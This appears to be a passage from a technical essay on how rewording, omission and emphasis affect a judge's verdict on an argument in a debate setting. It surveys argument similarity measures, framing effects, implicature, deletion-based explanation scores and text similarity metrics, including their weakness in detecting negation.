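A second version merges the first two lines into "The trial was randomised and its patients resemble ours". The two versions have four distinct premises between them and share only the third line. Their conclusions are the same. With σ = 0.5, the similarity is 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625.

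The similarity falls from 0.925 when σ = 0.1 to 0.325 when σ = 0.9. If an experimenter's neighbourhood included everything with a similarity of at least 0.5, the merged version could fall inside or outside it depending on σ, a weight that logic does not determine.

In a later paper, *Similarity Measures based on Compiled Arguments*, Amgoud and David treated the low score for merged premises as a fault. They break every premise into clauses, which are simple claims or their negations joined only by "or", and compare the clauses. Both versions of the argument about the trial then have the same three clauses, so their similarity is 1. This is an improvement for purposes such as counting objections, but for debate it hides the merging of the two lines, which lowers ρ from 3 to 2.

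The later method also distinguishes some arguments that are logically equivalent. "It is raining or it is not" and "The trial was randomised or it was not" are both logically true, and the 2018 definition treats them as equivalent when they stand as conclusions without premises. The later method compares their clauses and treats them as different, because one is about rain and the other is about a trial.

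Two similarity measures can give the same value for equivalent conclusions and different values for all others. *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (Heldring and Torres, 2026) compares the conclusions "The earth is round" and "The earth is round and blue" by listing the consequences of each. The first conclusion has one entry on its list (itself), the second has four, and they share one, so the similarity is 1/4. Another of Amgoud and David's measures compares the situations in which each conclusion is true. Of the four combinations of round or not and blue or not, the first conclusion is true in two and the second is true in one of those two, so the similarity is 1/2. Both measures give 1 only when the conclusions are equivalent.

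Heldring and Torres also apply their measure to ordinary text. They use a language model to extract each argument's conclusion and premises, and a second model to predict which statements entail which. They tested this method by using it to classify 1,137 arguments about doping, vaccines and cryptocurrency. It scored between 0.84 and 0.88 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.78 to 0.87 for a general-purpose text representation from OpenAI. This suggests that premises and conclusions are useful for sorting arguments, but the experiment doesn't test whether pairs with a similarity of 1 are equivalent.

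Judgements of equivalence are worth checking, because both models and people can get them wrong. Heldring and Torres report that entailment models exceed 90% accuracy in several studies. But equivalence takes two entailment judgements, one in each direction. If each is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time. Heldring and Torres themselves give "John is Susan's brother" and "Susan is John's sister" as equivalent premises. The first entails that John is male and the second that Susan is female, so they are equivalent only for a reader who takes both facts from the names.

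In *A Context-Sensitive Multi-Level Similarity Framework for First-Order Logic Arguments*, David, Delobelle and Mailly (2026) extend these measures to sentences with "every" and "some". For example, they convert "Every dog loves some bone" into a formula that assigns a particular bone to each dog. Converted formulas are easier to compare but not always equivalent to the originals. The authors also want the measures to reflect wording, so that an argument about a house is closer to one about an apartment than to one about a banana.

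*When Are Two Arguments the Same?* ignores the content of arguments and instead defines equivalence by their place in a network of attacks. Two arguments on unrelated subjects can then be equivalent if the patterns of attack around them match. This definition may be useful for studying the structure of a debate, but it can't be used to test whether an edit has preserved an argument's content.

### Forty with heart attacks and 960 without

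"40 in 1,000 treated patients had a heart attack" and "960 in 1,000 treated patients had no heart attack" are logically equivalent only if the researchers know what happened to every patient. If they lost contact with 30 patients, they may have recorded 40 heart attacks and only 930 patients without one.

The numbers also have to be read as exact. "40 had a heart attack" can mean that at least 40 did, and "960 had none" can mean that at least 960 had none. On these readings, the two sentences have the same truth value only if exactly 40 people had a heart attack.

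The psychologist David Mandel made this point about a well-known problem in which a disease threatens 600 people. Readers tend to favour a programme that will certainly save 200 people, but not one under which 400 will certainly die. If the numbers mean "at least", more than 200 people may be saved under the first programme and more than 400 may die under the second, so it is reasonable to prefer the first. When Mandel asked participants how they had understood the numbers, most said "at least".

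Mandel also added the word "exactly" and found a smaller difference between the two wordings, though the reduction could have been due to chance. Simmons and Nelson (2013, *Exactly*) repeated this with about two and a half times as many people and still found a strong difference. Mandel disputed some of their points in a reply. If Simmons and Nelson's result is right, the "at least" reading can't fully explain the difference. But it is little evidence of how people read the numbers without "exactly", so an experimenter still can't assume that the plain sentences are equivalent for every reader.

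*Rationalising Framing Effects* argues that a reader is justified in taking "40" to mean "at least 40" only if the number actually has that meaning, either by convention or because the context adds it. On this view, asking people how they read a sentence doesn't establish what it means.

Suppose the argument says "exactly" and accounts for every patient. The two sentences are now logically equivalent, but they may still carry different information. The encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* gives the usual definition of a framing effect, in which equivalent descriptions of a decision problem lead to systematically different decisions. Psychologists have commonly taken such effects as evidence that people's decisions are incoherent. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, object that logical equivalence is not enough to support this conclusion. They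 argue that the descriptions must also be information equivalent, meaning that a reader can infer nothing relevant to the decision from which description the writer picked.

This is compatible with the rule that equivalent claims get equal credences, because a judge learns both what a sentence says and that its author chose to write it. "40 had a heart attack" and "960 had none" are equivalent, but "The author wrote that 40 had a heart attack" and "The author wrote that 960 had none" are not.

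Suppose a doctor sees only one of these sentences and thinks 40 in 1,000 is as likely as not to be a high rate for such patients. Suppose also that authors mention the heart attacks 80% of the time when the rate is high and 50% of the time when it is not, and otherwise mention the patients who had none. After reading about the 40, the doctor should give a high rate a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 0.62. After reading about the 960, the probability should be 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29. These probabilities differ by 0.33 even though the doctor reasons correctly in both cases.

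Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how the two explanations apply to ground beef, which people rate more highly when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat". The traditional explanation is that "lean" has better associations, which makes the difference a bias. The alternative is that "75% lean" suggests beef is usually less lean than this, while "25% fat" suggests it is usually less fatty.

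If this suggestion is part of what the words mean, the labels were never equivalent. Fisher, in *Meaning and framing*, examines whether information about such a reference point belongs to a sentence's meaning or to what readers infer from its use. Claus, in *Framing effects as a semantic puzzle*, tests another account, Bart Geurts's, in which the wording affects which alternatives a reader imagines. Someone who reads about 40 heart attacks may compare 40 with other possible numbers of heart attacks, while someone who reads about 960 healthy patients may compare 960 with other possible numbers of healthy patients.

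The argument about the drug leaves less to infer than a label on beef because it also gives the rate for untreated patients. A reader who knows that 60 in 1,000 untreated patients had a heart attack doesn't need the author's choice of words to tell whether 40 is low. The wording might still reveal something about the author, since a debater who wanted the drug to look effective would be unlikely to compare 960 with 940.

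Sher and McKenzie's condition also limits what we can conclude from Zhang and colleagues' experiment with reworded odds. A change in the model's advice is a mistake only if the choice of wording carried no relevant information. An experimenter can ensure this by choosing the wording at random and telling the judge so. A judge who still gives different verdicts on the 40 and the 960 is then making a mistake.

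## Leaving things out and changing the emphasis

An editor who rewords a line or swaps it for an equivalent one tries to keep the argument's content. Deleting a line removes content, so the verdict may reasonably change. How large a change is reasonable depends on what the reader would have believed without the line.

### What readers assume about a missing line

If an editor deletes the line saying that the trial's patients resemble the hospital's own, a doctor who reads the rest doesn't conclude that the patients are different. The doctor falls back on a prior, the credence he or she would have had without ever seeing the line. For a deleted subclaim i, the size of the change is

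|c_i(a) − p_i|,

where c_i(a) is the credence after reading the full argument and p_i is the prior.

Suppose two doctors have the same credences after reading all four lines: 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 and, for the resemblance, 0.90. One works in a general hospital and assumes that trial patients are usually like the patients there, with a prior of 0.80. The other runs a ward for people over 85 and has a prior of 0.30. The same deletion changes the first doctor's credence in the resemblance by 0.10 and the second's by 0.60. The table gives the verdicts if errors are independent.

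| How the reader handles the fourth subclaim | Credence in it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the line | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Line missing, assumes the patients are alike | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Line missing, doubts that they are alike | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Line missing, treats it as false | 0 | 0 |
| Line missing, never thinks of the question | none | 0.88 |

In the last row, the deletion raises the verdict because the reader stops doubting something that no longer comes to mind. So a debater with poor evidence for a premise may do better by not mentioning it, unless the opponent brings it up.

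Silence can also be evidence. Swanson (2016), in *Omissive Implicature*, argues that by not saying something, speakers can imply that they lacked sufficient reason to say it. Suppose the first doctor thinks a debater would include the line 90% of the time if the patients were alike and 30% of the time if they were not. If the line is missing, the doctor's credence that the patients were alike should fall from 0.80 to (0.8 × 0.1)/(0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 0.36. If an experimenter deletes lines at random and tells the doctor so, the omission is not evidence and the credence should stay at 0.80.

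*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) asks language models to decide whether an absence justifies a negative answer or leaves the matter unknown. The answer depends on how complete the source is. If a trial report lists every side effect and strokes are not on the list, the reader can conclude that there were none. Four lines from a debater are not a complete list, so the reader usually can't draw a negative conclusion from what they leave out.

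A judge who doesn't notice a gap can't draw any conclusion from it. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models were poor at detecting omitted text and did worse when less was missing. Newer models may do better, but the result suggests that the smallest deletions are the easiest to overlook. Placeholders in the gaps helped the models considerably. In a judge experiment, though, a placeholder would be a further edit, because the judge would then know that text had been removed.

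Withdrawing a line is different from never showing it. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) examines models that are told to set evidence aside after they have read it and given an answer. The evidence and the first answer are still in the conversation, and either can influence the next answer. To measure p_i, an experimenter therefore needs readers who have never seen the line, or a new session with the model.

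### Spare support, needed premises and qualifications

The review of 60 studies, which adapts an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, includes 40 favourable ones. An editor can delete 19 of these and still leave a majority, 21 out of 41. Reporting a favourable study as unfavourable has a larger effect than deleting it, because it also adds one to the unfavourable count. Ten such errors are enough to overturn the conclusion.

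The deletions use up the spare support even while the conclusion stands. After ten deletions, 30 of 50 studies are favourable and ρ has risen from 4 to 6. After 19, ρ is 21 and a single error would overturn the conclusion. An experimenter who checks only the conclusion would see no change until the twentieth deletion.

Other arguments need every premise they have. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) describes an automatic way to find the necessary premises in problems with numbers. A program deletes one sentence that contains a digit, and a language model predicts whether the problem can still be solved. The program labels the sentence essential if the model predicts that it can't, and redundant otherwise. In the drug argument, this procedure would test only the second line, since the others contain no digits. It also suits problems with a definite solution better than arguments whose readers can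 supply a missing premise themselves. For example, the line about the patients is close to redundant for the doctor in the general hospital but essential for the doctor on the ward for the very old.

Deleting a qualification or a piece of contrary evidence makes an argument look stronger. Suppose the drug argument has a fifth line, "A smaller trial found no difference", which lowers the doctor's credence that the difference is not chance from 0.96 to 0.80, and the verdict from 0.80 to 0.66. If an editor deletes the line, the verdict returns to 0.80, and every remaining sentence is as true as before. A check that compares the remaining sentences with the original would find nothing wrong.

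### Why deletion needs a one-way distance

The full drug argument entails the version without its fourth line, but the shorter version doesn't entail the full one. A symmetric distance gives both directions the same number. A one-way distance from text a to text b could instead be

d(a → b) = P(everything in a is true and something in b is false).

This is zero whenever a entails b, and it satisfies the triangle inequality. It is zero from the full argument to the shorter one. From the shorter argument to the full one, it is the probability that the first three lines are true and the fourth is false. With the doctor's original credences and independent errors, that is 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.10, or about 0.09.

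The one-way distances in the two directions add up to the probability that exactly one of the texts is true, which is the symmetric distance used earlier for nearly equivalent claims. That distance is 0.09 whether the editor deletes the line or adds it, although only the addition can introduce a falsehood. A one-way distance of zero shows only that the edited text makes no new claims. The deletion can still do harm, because the missing line may have been the reason to believe the conclusion.

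Deleting words from inside a sentence can reverse the direction of entailment. If an editor cuts "under 70" from "Every patient under 70 improved", the result is "Every patient improved", which claims more, so the short version entails the long one.

An experimenter can often predict which way a deletion should move the verdict. Removing support should usually lower it or leave it unchanged, and removing contrary evidence should usually raise it or leave it unchanged. A judge whose verdict never changes fails this test if the deleted line mattered.

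### Leaving out one study at a time

A meta-analysis pools several studies of one question into a single estimate. To measure the effect of deletions, statisticians use a leave-one-out analysis, which repeats the calculation once for each study, with that study missing. The same method applied to an argument gives a neighbourhood of versions that each lack one line, so an argument with four lines has four such versions.

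*Neuronavigation-guided precise resection versus conventional glioma surgery* pools 30 studies that compare ways of operating on brain tumours. The pooled odds ratio was 2.37 (95% confidence interval 2.05 to 2.74), where 1 would mean no difference. When the researchers left out one study at a time, the ratio stayed between 2.33 and 2.42.

Researchers also need a threshold for how much change is too much. Under one test in *The Associations Between Digital Exclusion and Physical or Cognitive Function*, a study is influential if removing it moves the estimate outside the original 95% interval. By that test, no study in the tumour analysis is influential. Without a numerical threshold, a word like "robust" can cover large changes. *MicroRNA‐210 level as a biomarker for pre‐eclampsia severity* reports that leaving out any one study did not drastically change its result for mild cases, but the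 estimate ranged from 2.25 to 3.76 depending on which study was left out.

The interval test is easier to pass when the data are poor, because a wide interval leaves more room for the estimate to move. *Effects of Strength Training on Body Composition, Physical Performance* also uses Cook's distance, which is larger the more the estimate shifts when a study is removed. The cut-off is 4 divided by the number of studies, so it gets stricter as the number of studies grows.

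Leave-one-out analysis can miss duplicate support. If two trials are each enough to establish a conclusion, deleting either one doesn't change the conclusion, but deleting both removes all its support. Fractional block sensitivity avoids this by considering sets of subclaims, but the number of sets grows quickly. An editor could choose 15 different sets to delete from four lines, and more than a billion billion from 60 studies.

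When a statistician leaves a study out of a meta-analysis, the formula pools the rest as though the missing study had never existed. A judge reading an argument with a part left out may instead fill the gap with a prior belief or wonder why the part is missing. The judge's verdict can therefore change more or less than the pooled estimate would.

### Deleting a passage and keeping only that passage

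Researchers who want to know which parts of a text a model relies on also delete passages. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven collections of texts in which people had marked the passages that support an answer. They also proposed two scores for the passages that a model's explanation picks out. If m(x) is the probability the model gives its original answer after reading text x, and r is a passage in x, then

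comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

A high comprehensiveness score means that the model relied on the passage. A negative score means that the model became more confident when the passage was removed. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score means that the passage is enough by itself.

Used together on an argument, the scores can distinguish a redundant line from an irrelevant one, which leave-one-out analysis cannot do.

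| Role of the line | Verdict falls without it | Verdict falls with only that line left |
|---|---|---|
| Needed, along with other lines | yes | yes |
| Enough alone, and the only such line | yes | no |
| Enough alone, but duplicated elsewhere | no | no |
| Irrelevant | no | yes |

For models that rank every word by importance, DeYoung and colleagues deleted increasing shares of the top-ranked words and averaged the results. On film reviews, deleting the words that one common method ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.187 on average. Deleting words at random lowered it by 0.058, so some of the drop came from deletion itself. They said the best way to measure a model's reliance on a passage is an open question.

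Later researchers have questioned deletion itself. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) points out that deleting words produces texts unlike those the model was trained on, so the model may be reacting to how unusual they are. One remedy is to hide part of each word's numerical representation, in proportion to the word's importance. *Noiser* (2025) also does this, because plain deletion treats all the chosen words as equally important. The remedy works only for models, because a human judge can't be shown part of a word's numerical representation.

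*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses plain deletion, but it has every method remove the same number of distinct words and compares the results with random removal. The same precaution works with human judges. If deleting the line about the patients shifts a verdict no more than deleting a random passage of the same length, the line's content probably didn't cause the shift.

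The scores can also conflict with other tests. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the explanations that do best on one deletion test can do worst on sufficiency. The deletion test measures the share of important words someone has to remove before the model's decision flips. An experimenter who ranks lines by their effect on the verdict could also get a different order from each test.

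### Stress and the question being answered

An editor can keep every line and still change which ones stand out by reordering them, adding a heading or italicizing a word. Linguists call the stressed part of a sentence its focus. Roberts (2012), in *Information structure in discourse*, explains focus in terms of the question under discussion, the question speakers are trying to answer at a given point. This question may be unspoken, and stress helps listeners infer it.

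"The *trial's* patients resemble ours" answers the question "Whose patients resemble ours?", while "The trial's patients resemble *ours*" answers "Whom do the trial's patients resemble?", though both sentences are true in the same situations. "The trial *was* randomised" answers the question "Was the trial randomised?", which suggests that someone has denied it and may make a previously confident doctor doubt the randomisation.

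In Roberts's account, speakers often answer a large question by answering smaller ones, much as recursive debate splits a claim into subclaims. A statement is relevant if it addresses the question under discussion. The line about the hospital's patients looks like an aside under the heading "Was the trial well run?", but it may be the most important of the four lines under "Will the drug work here?"

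With "only", stress can change what a sentence claims. Compare these two:

- The researchers only tested the drug on *men* in the first year.
- The researchers only tested the drug on men in the *first* year.

With the stress on "men", the sentence means that nobody else received the drug in the first year, while stressing "first" means that men did not receive it in later years. This dependence of meaning on stress is called association with focus, and Beaver, Roberts and colleagues discuss it among the things that the question under discussion can help explain. An experimenter who moves the italics can therefore turn one subclaim into another.

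### What readers infer beyond the words

The philosopher H. P. Grice used the word implicature for something a speaker means without saying it. Some implicatures come with particular words, such as "but" and "even", which are both listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Implicature*. "Even the oldest patients had fewer heart attacks" implies that the oldest patients were the least likely to benefit. "The trial was small but randomised" and "The trial was randomised but small" report the same two facts, but the first sounds like a defence of the trial and the second like a criticism.

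"Therefore" is another such word, and it matters especially in arguments. "The trial was randomised and therefore its patients resemble ours" implies that the resemblance follows from the randomisation, which it doesn't. An edit that added "therefore" would introduce this bad inference even if both facts were true.

Other implicatures depend on the situation. Grice proposed that listeners expect a speaker to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as necessary, and interpret what they hear accordingly. If a debater says that some of the trial's patients resemble the hospital's, the judge will probably infer that not all of them do. Listeners also expect a speaker to describe events in the order they happened. "Some patients stopped taking the drug and had heart attacks" makes the drug look protective, while "Some patients had heart attacks and stopped taking the drug" makes it look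 useless. In logic, "A and B" is equivalent to "B and A", but a judge has good reason to respond differently to these two sentences.

Grice's best-known example is a letter of reference for a philosophy job that praises only the candidate's English and regular attendance. Readers conclude that the candidate is weak. Adding a true point in support of a claim can therefore lower a judge's verdict on it. If a debater's main point in favour of the heart drug is that the tablets are easy to swallow, the judge may suspect that there are no stronger points.

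Grice's theory assumes that speakers cooperate, but the encyclopedia entry objects that many conversations are between adversaries. In its example, a prosecutor asks a defendant whether he was in the bank on the day of a robbery. The defendant answers that he took his mother to the hospital that day, hoping the jury will infer that he was not in the bank. Debaters in a zero-sum game have the same incentive to mislead with true statements. An opponent can challenge the false inference only if the debate allows unstated claims to become subclaims.

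An experimenter can't reliably compute a list of these unstated claims. According to the encyclopedia entry, the reasoning that leads a listener from "some" to "not all" would equally support "not several", yet people rarely draw that conclusion. Asking readers what they inferred from each version is safer.

### Whether emphasis should move a judge

Political scientists and communication researchers study emphasis as a form of framing. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguishes equivalency framing from emphasis framing. Equivalency framing uses logically equivalent wordings, such as the 40 patients with heart attacks and the 960 without. Emphasis framing directs attention to some relevant considerations over others. For example, a speaker can present a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety.

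Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, want researchers to distinguish equivalence framing from emphasis framing and to stop using the general term "framing". Equivalence framing changes how a text presents the same information, but emphasis framing often changes the information itself. If an article about free speech and an article about safety produce different opinions, the reason may be that one contains better arguments. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, cites a review that found about nine in ten frames in political experiments were emphasis frames. Brugman defends studying both types, partly because real speakers choose what to highlight as well as how to word it.

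Most of this evidence therefore doesn't separate the effect of emphasis from the effect of omission. An experimenter can separate them by keeping every sentence in both versions and varying only the order, headings or stress. The earlier edit that put "a third fewer heart attacks" in front of the counts of 40 and 60 is an equivalency frame by Druckman's definition, since the counts already imply the reduction of a third. The edit would not be an equivalency frame if the editor had also deleted the counts.

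One view is that emphasis gives a judge no evidence about the conclusion, so a good judge ignores it. Critics of framing also worry that people automatically rely on whatever they have heard most recently or most often, which would let a debater win by repetition.

The other view is that a speaker's emphasis shows what they consider relevant, and a listener can reasonably take this into account. Druckman leans this way. In experiments he reviews, people who read about the rally seemed to think consciously about whether free speech or safety mattered more, instead of adopting whichever idea came to mind. Other readers rejected frames that conflicted with their convictions.

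Survey results about foreign journalists support this view. When interviewers asked Americans whether Communist reporters should be free to work in the United States, 36% said yes. When interviewers first asked whether a Communist country should admit American reporters, 73% said yes to the question about Communist reporters. Asking the questions in this order reminded people of fairness but gave them no facts about Communist reporters. It is hard to call the answers given with this reminder less competent than those given without it.

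Whether a judge should respond to emphasis seems to depend on who chose it and what the judge had overlooked. A neutral expert's emphasis is some evidence of what matters, and a debater's is weaker evidence because the debater wants to win. Emphasis that an experimenter assigns at random, and announces as random, is no evidence, though it can remind a judge of a neglected point. To separate reminders from mistakes, the experimenter could ask judges to consider the relevance of every line before giving a verdict. If random emphasis still changes their verdicts, being reminded of a neglected point is no longer a good justification for the change.

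### A combining rule that changes with the text

The formal theory does not account for emphasis, because ρ-stability holds the combining rule M_D fixed. Emphasis can change a judge's combining rule without changing any credence, as the word "Incidentally" did in the earlier example.

Some judges' verdicts are a weighted average of their credences in the subclaims. If emphasis shifts a weight of δ from subclaim i to subclaim j, such a verdict changes by δ × (c_j − c_i). Moving a weight of 0.2 from the randomisation to the resemblance between patients lowers the verdict by 0.014 if the credences are 0.97 and 0.90 respectively. If the credence in the resemblance is 0.30 instead, the same shift lowers the verdict by 0.134. The effect of emphasis on such a judge depends on how unequal the credences are, which ε and ρ don't measure.

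For judges who use yes-or-no rules, we can add a term to the earlier bound. Let M be the judge's rule before the edit and M′ the rule after it, and define

η = P[M(z) ≠ M′(z)],

where z is a set of answers drawn from the judge's original credences. If the judge treats errors as independent, the verdict moves by at most η + qKd. The term qKd covers changes in the credences, as before, and η covers the change of rule. This extension is original here, like the bound it builds on.

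A heading that makes the doctor treat the fourth line as an aside has the same effect as "Incidentally". M requires all four subclaims and M′ only the first three, so they differ when the first three are true and the fourth is false. Here η is just under 0.09. If the doctor's credence in the fourth subclaim is instead 0.30, η is about 0.6 and the heading raises the verdict from 0.27 to 0.88. The heading is the same in both cases, and nothing in the theory limits η.

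## What similarity measures treat as close

The bounds on a judge's verdict all contain a distance d between two texts, which the experimenter has to supply. Asking a panel of readers about hundreds of edits would be slow, so researchers usually compute a similarity score instead. The simplest scores count words, others use neural networks, and some are ratings from a person or a language model.

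### Counting shared words

Edit distance, the earlier example of a metric on text, counts changed words. Frank and Afli divide it by the number of words in the longer text, which puts short and long sentences on the same scale from 0 to 1. They used this score to choose a model for writing paraphrases and preferred larger distances, because a paraphrase that copies most of the original is a weak test.

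Jaccard similarity ignores word order and repetition. If A and B are the sets of different words in the two texts, then

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in at least one. The table applies both measures to lines from the drug argument.

| Edit | Words changed | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Add "not" to "The trial was randomised" | 1 | 0.80 |
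| Replace that line with "Chance decided which patients got the drug" | 7 | 0.10 |
| Change 40 heart attacks among treated patients to 60 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Swap the 40 and the 60 | 2 | 1.00 |

The only edit that keeps the meaning gets the worst score on both measures. The last edit turns a helpful drug into a harmful one, and Jaccard similarity can't detect it. Real collections of text show the same pattern. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), an audit of software that uses similarity scores to approve changes to text, found a typical Jaccard similarity of 0.72 between a statement and its reversal, but only 0.06 between a statement and a faithful full rewrite.

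### Comparing vectors

Newer measures first turn text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers produced by a neural network. The usual way to compare two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

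A sentence embedding is a single vector for a whole sentence or passage, so comparing two texts takes one cosine. BERTScore instead gives each token (a word or part of a word) its own vector, which also depends on the words around it. It then matches every token with the most similar token in the other text. For an original x with tokens x_i and an edited text y with tokens y_j,

R = (1/|x|) × Σ_i max_j cos(x_i, y_j)

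P = (1/|y|) × Σ_j max_i cos(x_i, y_j)

F = 2PR / (P + R),

where |x| and |y| are the numbers of tokens. R, the recall, falls when something in the original has no counterpart in the edited text. P, the precision, falls when the edited text contains something new. A deletion therefore lowers R and leaves P high, much like the one-way distance for omissions. Researchers usually report only F, which loses this information.

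*COMPASS* (2026) uses BERTScore to compare the outputs of AI systems and recommends it because it handles paraphrase and varied vocabulary better than word-matching scores do. Its weakness is that the formula gives every token equal weight, regardless of its effect on meaning. Suppose an editor adds "not" to a four-token sentence, the original tokens still match with a cosine of 1, and the best match for "not" is 0.6. Then R = 1, P = 4.6/5 = 0.92 and F = 0.96. Adding "broadly" would give the same result if its best match were also 0.6.

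*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) argues that similarity between sentence embeddings mainly reflects topic. If so, "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" would be treated as close even though they contradict each other, because both are about the colour of a horse.

### Entailment scores, ratings and extracted claims

A natural language inference model estimates the probability that one text entails another. Running it in both directions tests for mutual entailment, the strict standard for a paraphrase, but the experimenter has to decide how to combine the two probabilities. If an editor deletes a line, the model might give 0.95 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. The average is 0.5, but the lower value, 0.05, is the better measure of whether the texts are equivalent.

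People can also rate similarity directly. The standard scale for semantic textual similarity runs from 0, for texts on different topics, to 5, for complete equivalence. A 4 means only unimportant details differ, and a 3 means the texts are roughly equivalent but some important information differs or is missing. By these definitions, the average of 3 that Frank and Afli accept for paraphrases would allow a paraphrase that had lost important information.

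Language models can give the same kind of rating, but the result depends on the instructions. The prompt in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) instructs raters to consider meaning, sentence structure and shared vocabulary, so a rater who follows it should give a faithful rewording a lower score for using new words. The paper also compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and found that models agreed with people most closely on 0–5.

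Another approach breaks each text into small units, either whole claims or the parts of a graph, and compares those. In Abstract Meaning Representation, a standard graph format, "The trial was randomised" has three parts: a randomising, a trial, and a link marking the trial as the thing randomised. "The trial was not randomised" has the same three parts plus a mark for negation. A measure called Smatch finds the best match between two graphs and combines precision and recall as BERTScore does. Here P = 3/4 and R = 1, so F = 0.86. The negation is explicit in the graph, but it counts as just one of four parts in the score.

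Comparing extracted claims also requires deciding whether two claims match. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) considers word overlap, BERTScore and a language model for this. It notes that word overlap fails on paraphrases and that embeddings handle negation badly, and it tries using the language model as a rater as a possible remedy. Extraction therefore still leaves the problem of measuring similarity between single claims.

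The next table gives the response we should expect to each kind of edit, judging from how the measures work.

| Measure | Rewording | Equivalent form | Omission | Change of emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | Far, even if faithful | Close if few words differ | Depends on the number of words cut | Far if whole lines move |
| Jaccard | Far, even if faithful | Close if few words differ | Depends on the number of words cut | No change if only the order differs |
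| BERTScore | Usually close | Close, but so are wrong figures | Lower recall, though only slightly in a long text | Close |
| Embedding cosine | Usually close | Close, but so are wrong figures | Slight change in a long text | Close |
| Two-way entailment | Close if the model recognises the paraphrase | Close if the model does the arithmetic | Fails in one direction | Close |
| Human or model rating | Close, unless the instructions count wording | Depends on whether the rater does the arithmetic | Depends on how much the line matters to the rater | Depends on the instructions |
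| Claims or graphs | Close if both texts yield the same claims | Far, unless a program standardises the figures | One claim fewer, whichever it is | No change if the comparison ignores order |

Most of these measures barely register emphasis, although a change of emphasis can move a verdict a long way.

### What attacks on classifiers revealed

Researchers who looked for edits that fool text classifiers were early users of these measures as limits. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, write a typical limit as

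1 − h · h′ ≤ ε,

where h and h′ are the embeddings of the two texts, scaled to length 1, and ε is the largest change the researcher allows. This defines a neighbourhood of radius ε around the original.

Morris and colleagues (2020) had people check the edits made by two attacks and found that many had changed the meaning. To satisfy human readers, they found, an edit needed a cosine of at least 0.9 between the vectors of a word and its replacement, and at least 0.98 between the vectors of the original and edited sentences. One of the attacks had required only 0.5 for words. Under the stricter limits, people's average agreement that an edit preserved meaning rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18 out of 5, depending on the collection of texts.

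Even a strict similarity limit depends on the measure used. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, tried to fool these measures with a program that replaced words with their opposites and kept the sentences that still scored as similar to the originals. It turned "Two men are sitting down" into "Two women are standing down", and the Universal Sentence Encoder, then a widely used embedding model, gave the pair a cosine of 0.93. An experimenter who trusted that score would blame a judge for changing the verdict, although the judge had read the sentence correctly. Such cases were the minority. At any given limit, Morris's program for fooling classifiers succeeded more than twice as often as the one for fooling the measures.

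These results are several years old and come from embedding models that are now obsolete. Newer models have reduced some of these failures but not others.

### Negation in newer models

*LexFlip* (2026) tested similarity measures on legal sentences and versions that reverse the law. Raw scores are hard to compare across measures, so it used the share of each measure's working range that a reversal takes up:

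(score for identical texts − score for the reversal) / (score for identical texts − score for unrelated texts).

One version of BERTScore gave identical sentences 1.000, reversals 0.982 and unrelated statutes 0.193. A reversal therefore lowered the score by 0.018, about 2% of the 0.807 drop for unrelated statutes. Across seven versions of BERTScore and sentence embeddings, this share was between 2.2% and 3.9%. Jaccard similarity was slightly better at distinguishing reversals from identical sentences, with a share of 7.9%.

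Two-way entailment used 67% of its range and ranked the texts correctly for 93.3% of items, but it gave identical sentences an average score of only 0.784. Researchers often require a measure to score at least 99% on identical texts. That rule would have excluded two-way entailment, the only measure that detected the reversals. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) applied the rule to measures for legal text and also checked whether unrelated sentences score zero. Several measures passed the first check but none passed the second, perhaps because unrelated legal sentences share so much vocabulary.

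Medical text gives similar results. *MedMeta* (2026) had language models write the conclusions of meta-analyses from either the real studies or negated versions of them, and used BERTScore to compare each conclusion with the published one. Gemini Flash 2.5 averaged 0.855 with the real studies and 0.845 with the negated ones. Four of the six model configurations scored slightly higher with the negated studies.

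*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* finds evidence that embeddings contain information about negation, although a simple comparison can hide it. A reversal usually changes one word, while a full rewrite changes nearly all of them, so comparing the two mixes a difference in meaning with a difference in wording. In all 180 such comparisons, the reversal moved the embedding less than the rewrite, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. The audit then separated the two differences by including pairs with few or many shared words and the same or opposite meaning, in all four combinations. With this design, reversal moved the embedding more than restatement in 29 of 36 comparisons.

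Embeddings respond to negation, but changes in wording can affect them much more. This matters for a judge experiment because a neighbourhood with a single similarity cut-off has to both accept faithful rewrites and reject one-word reversals.

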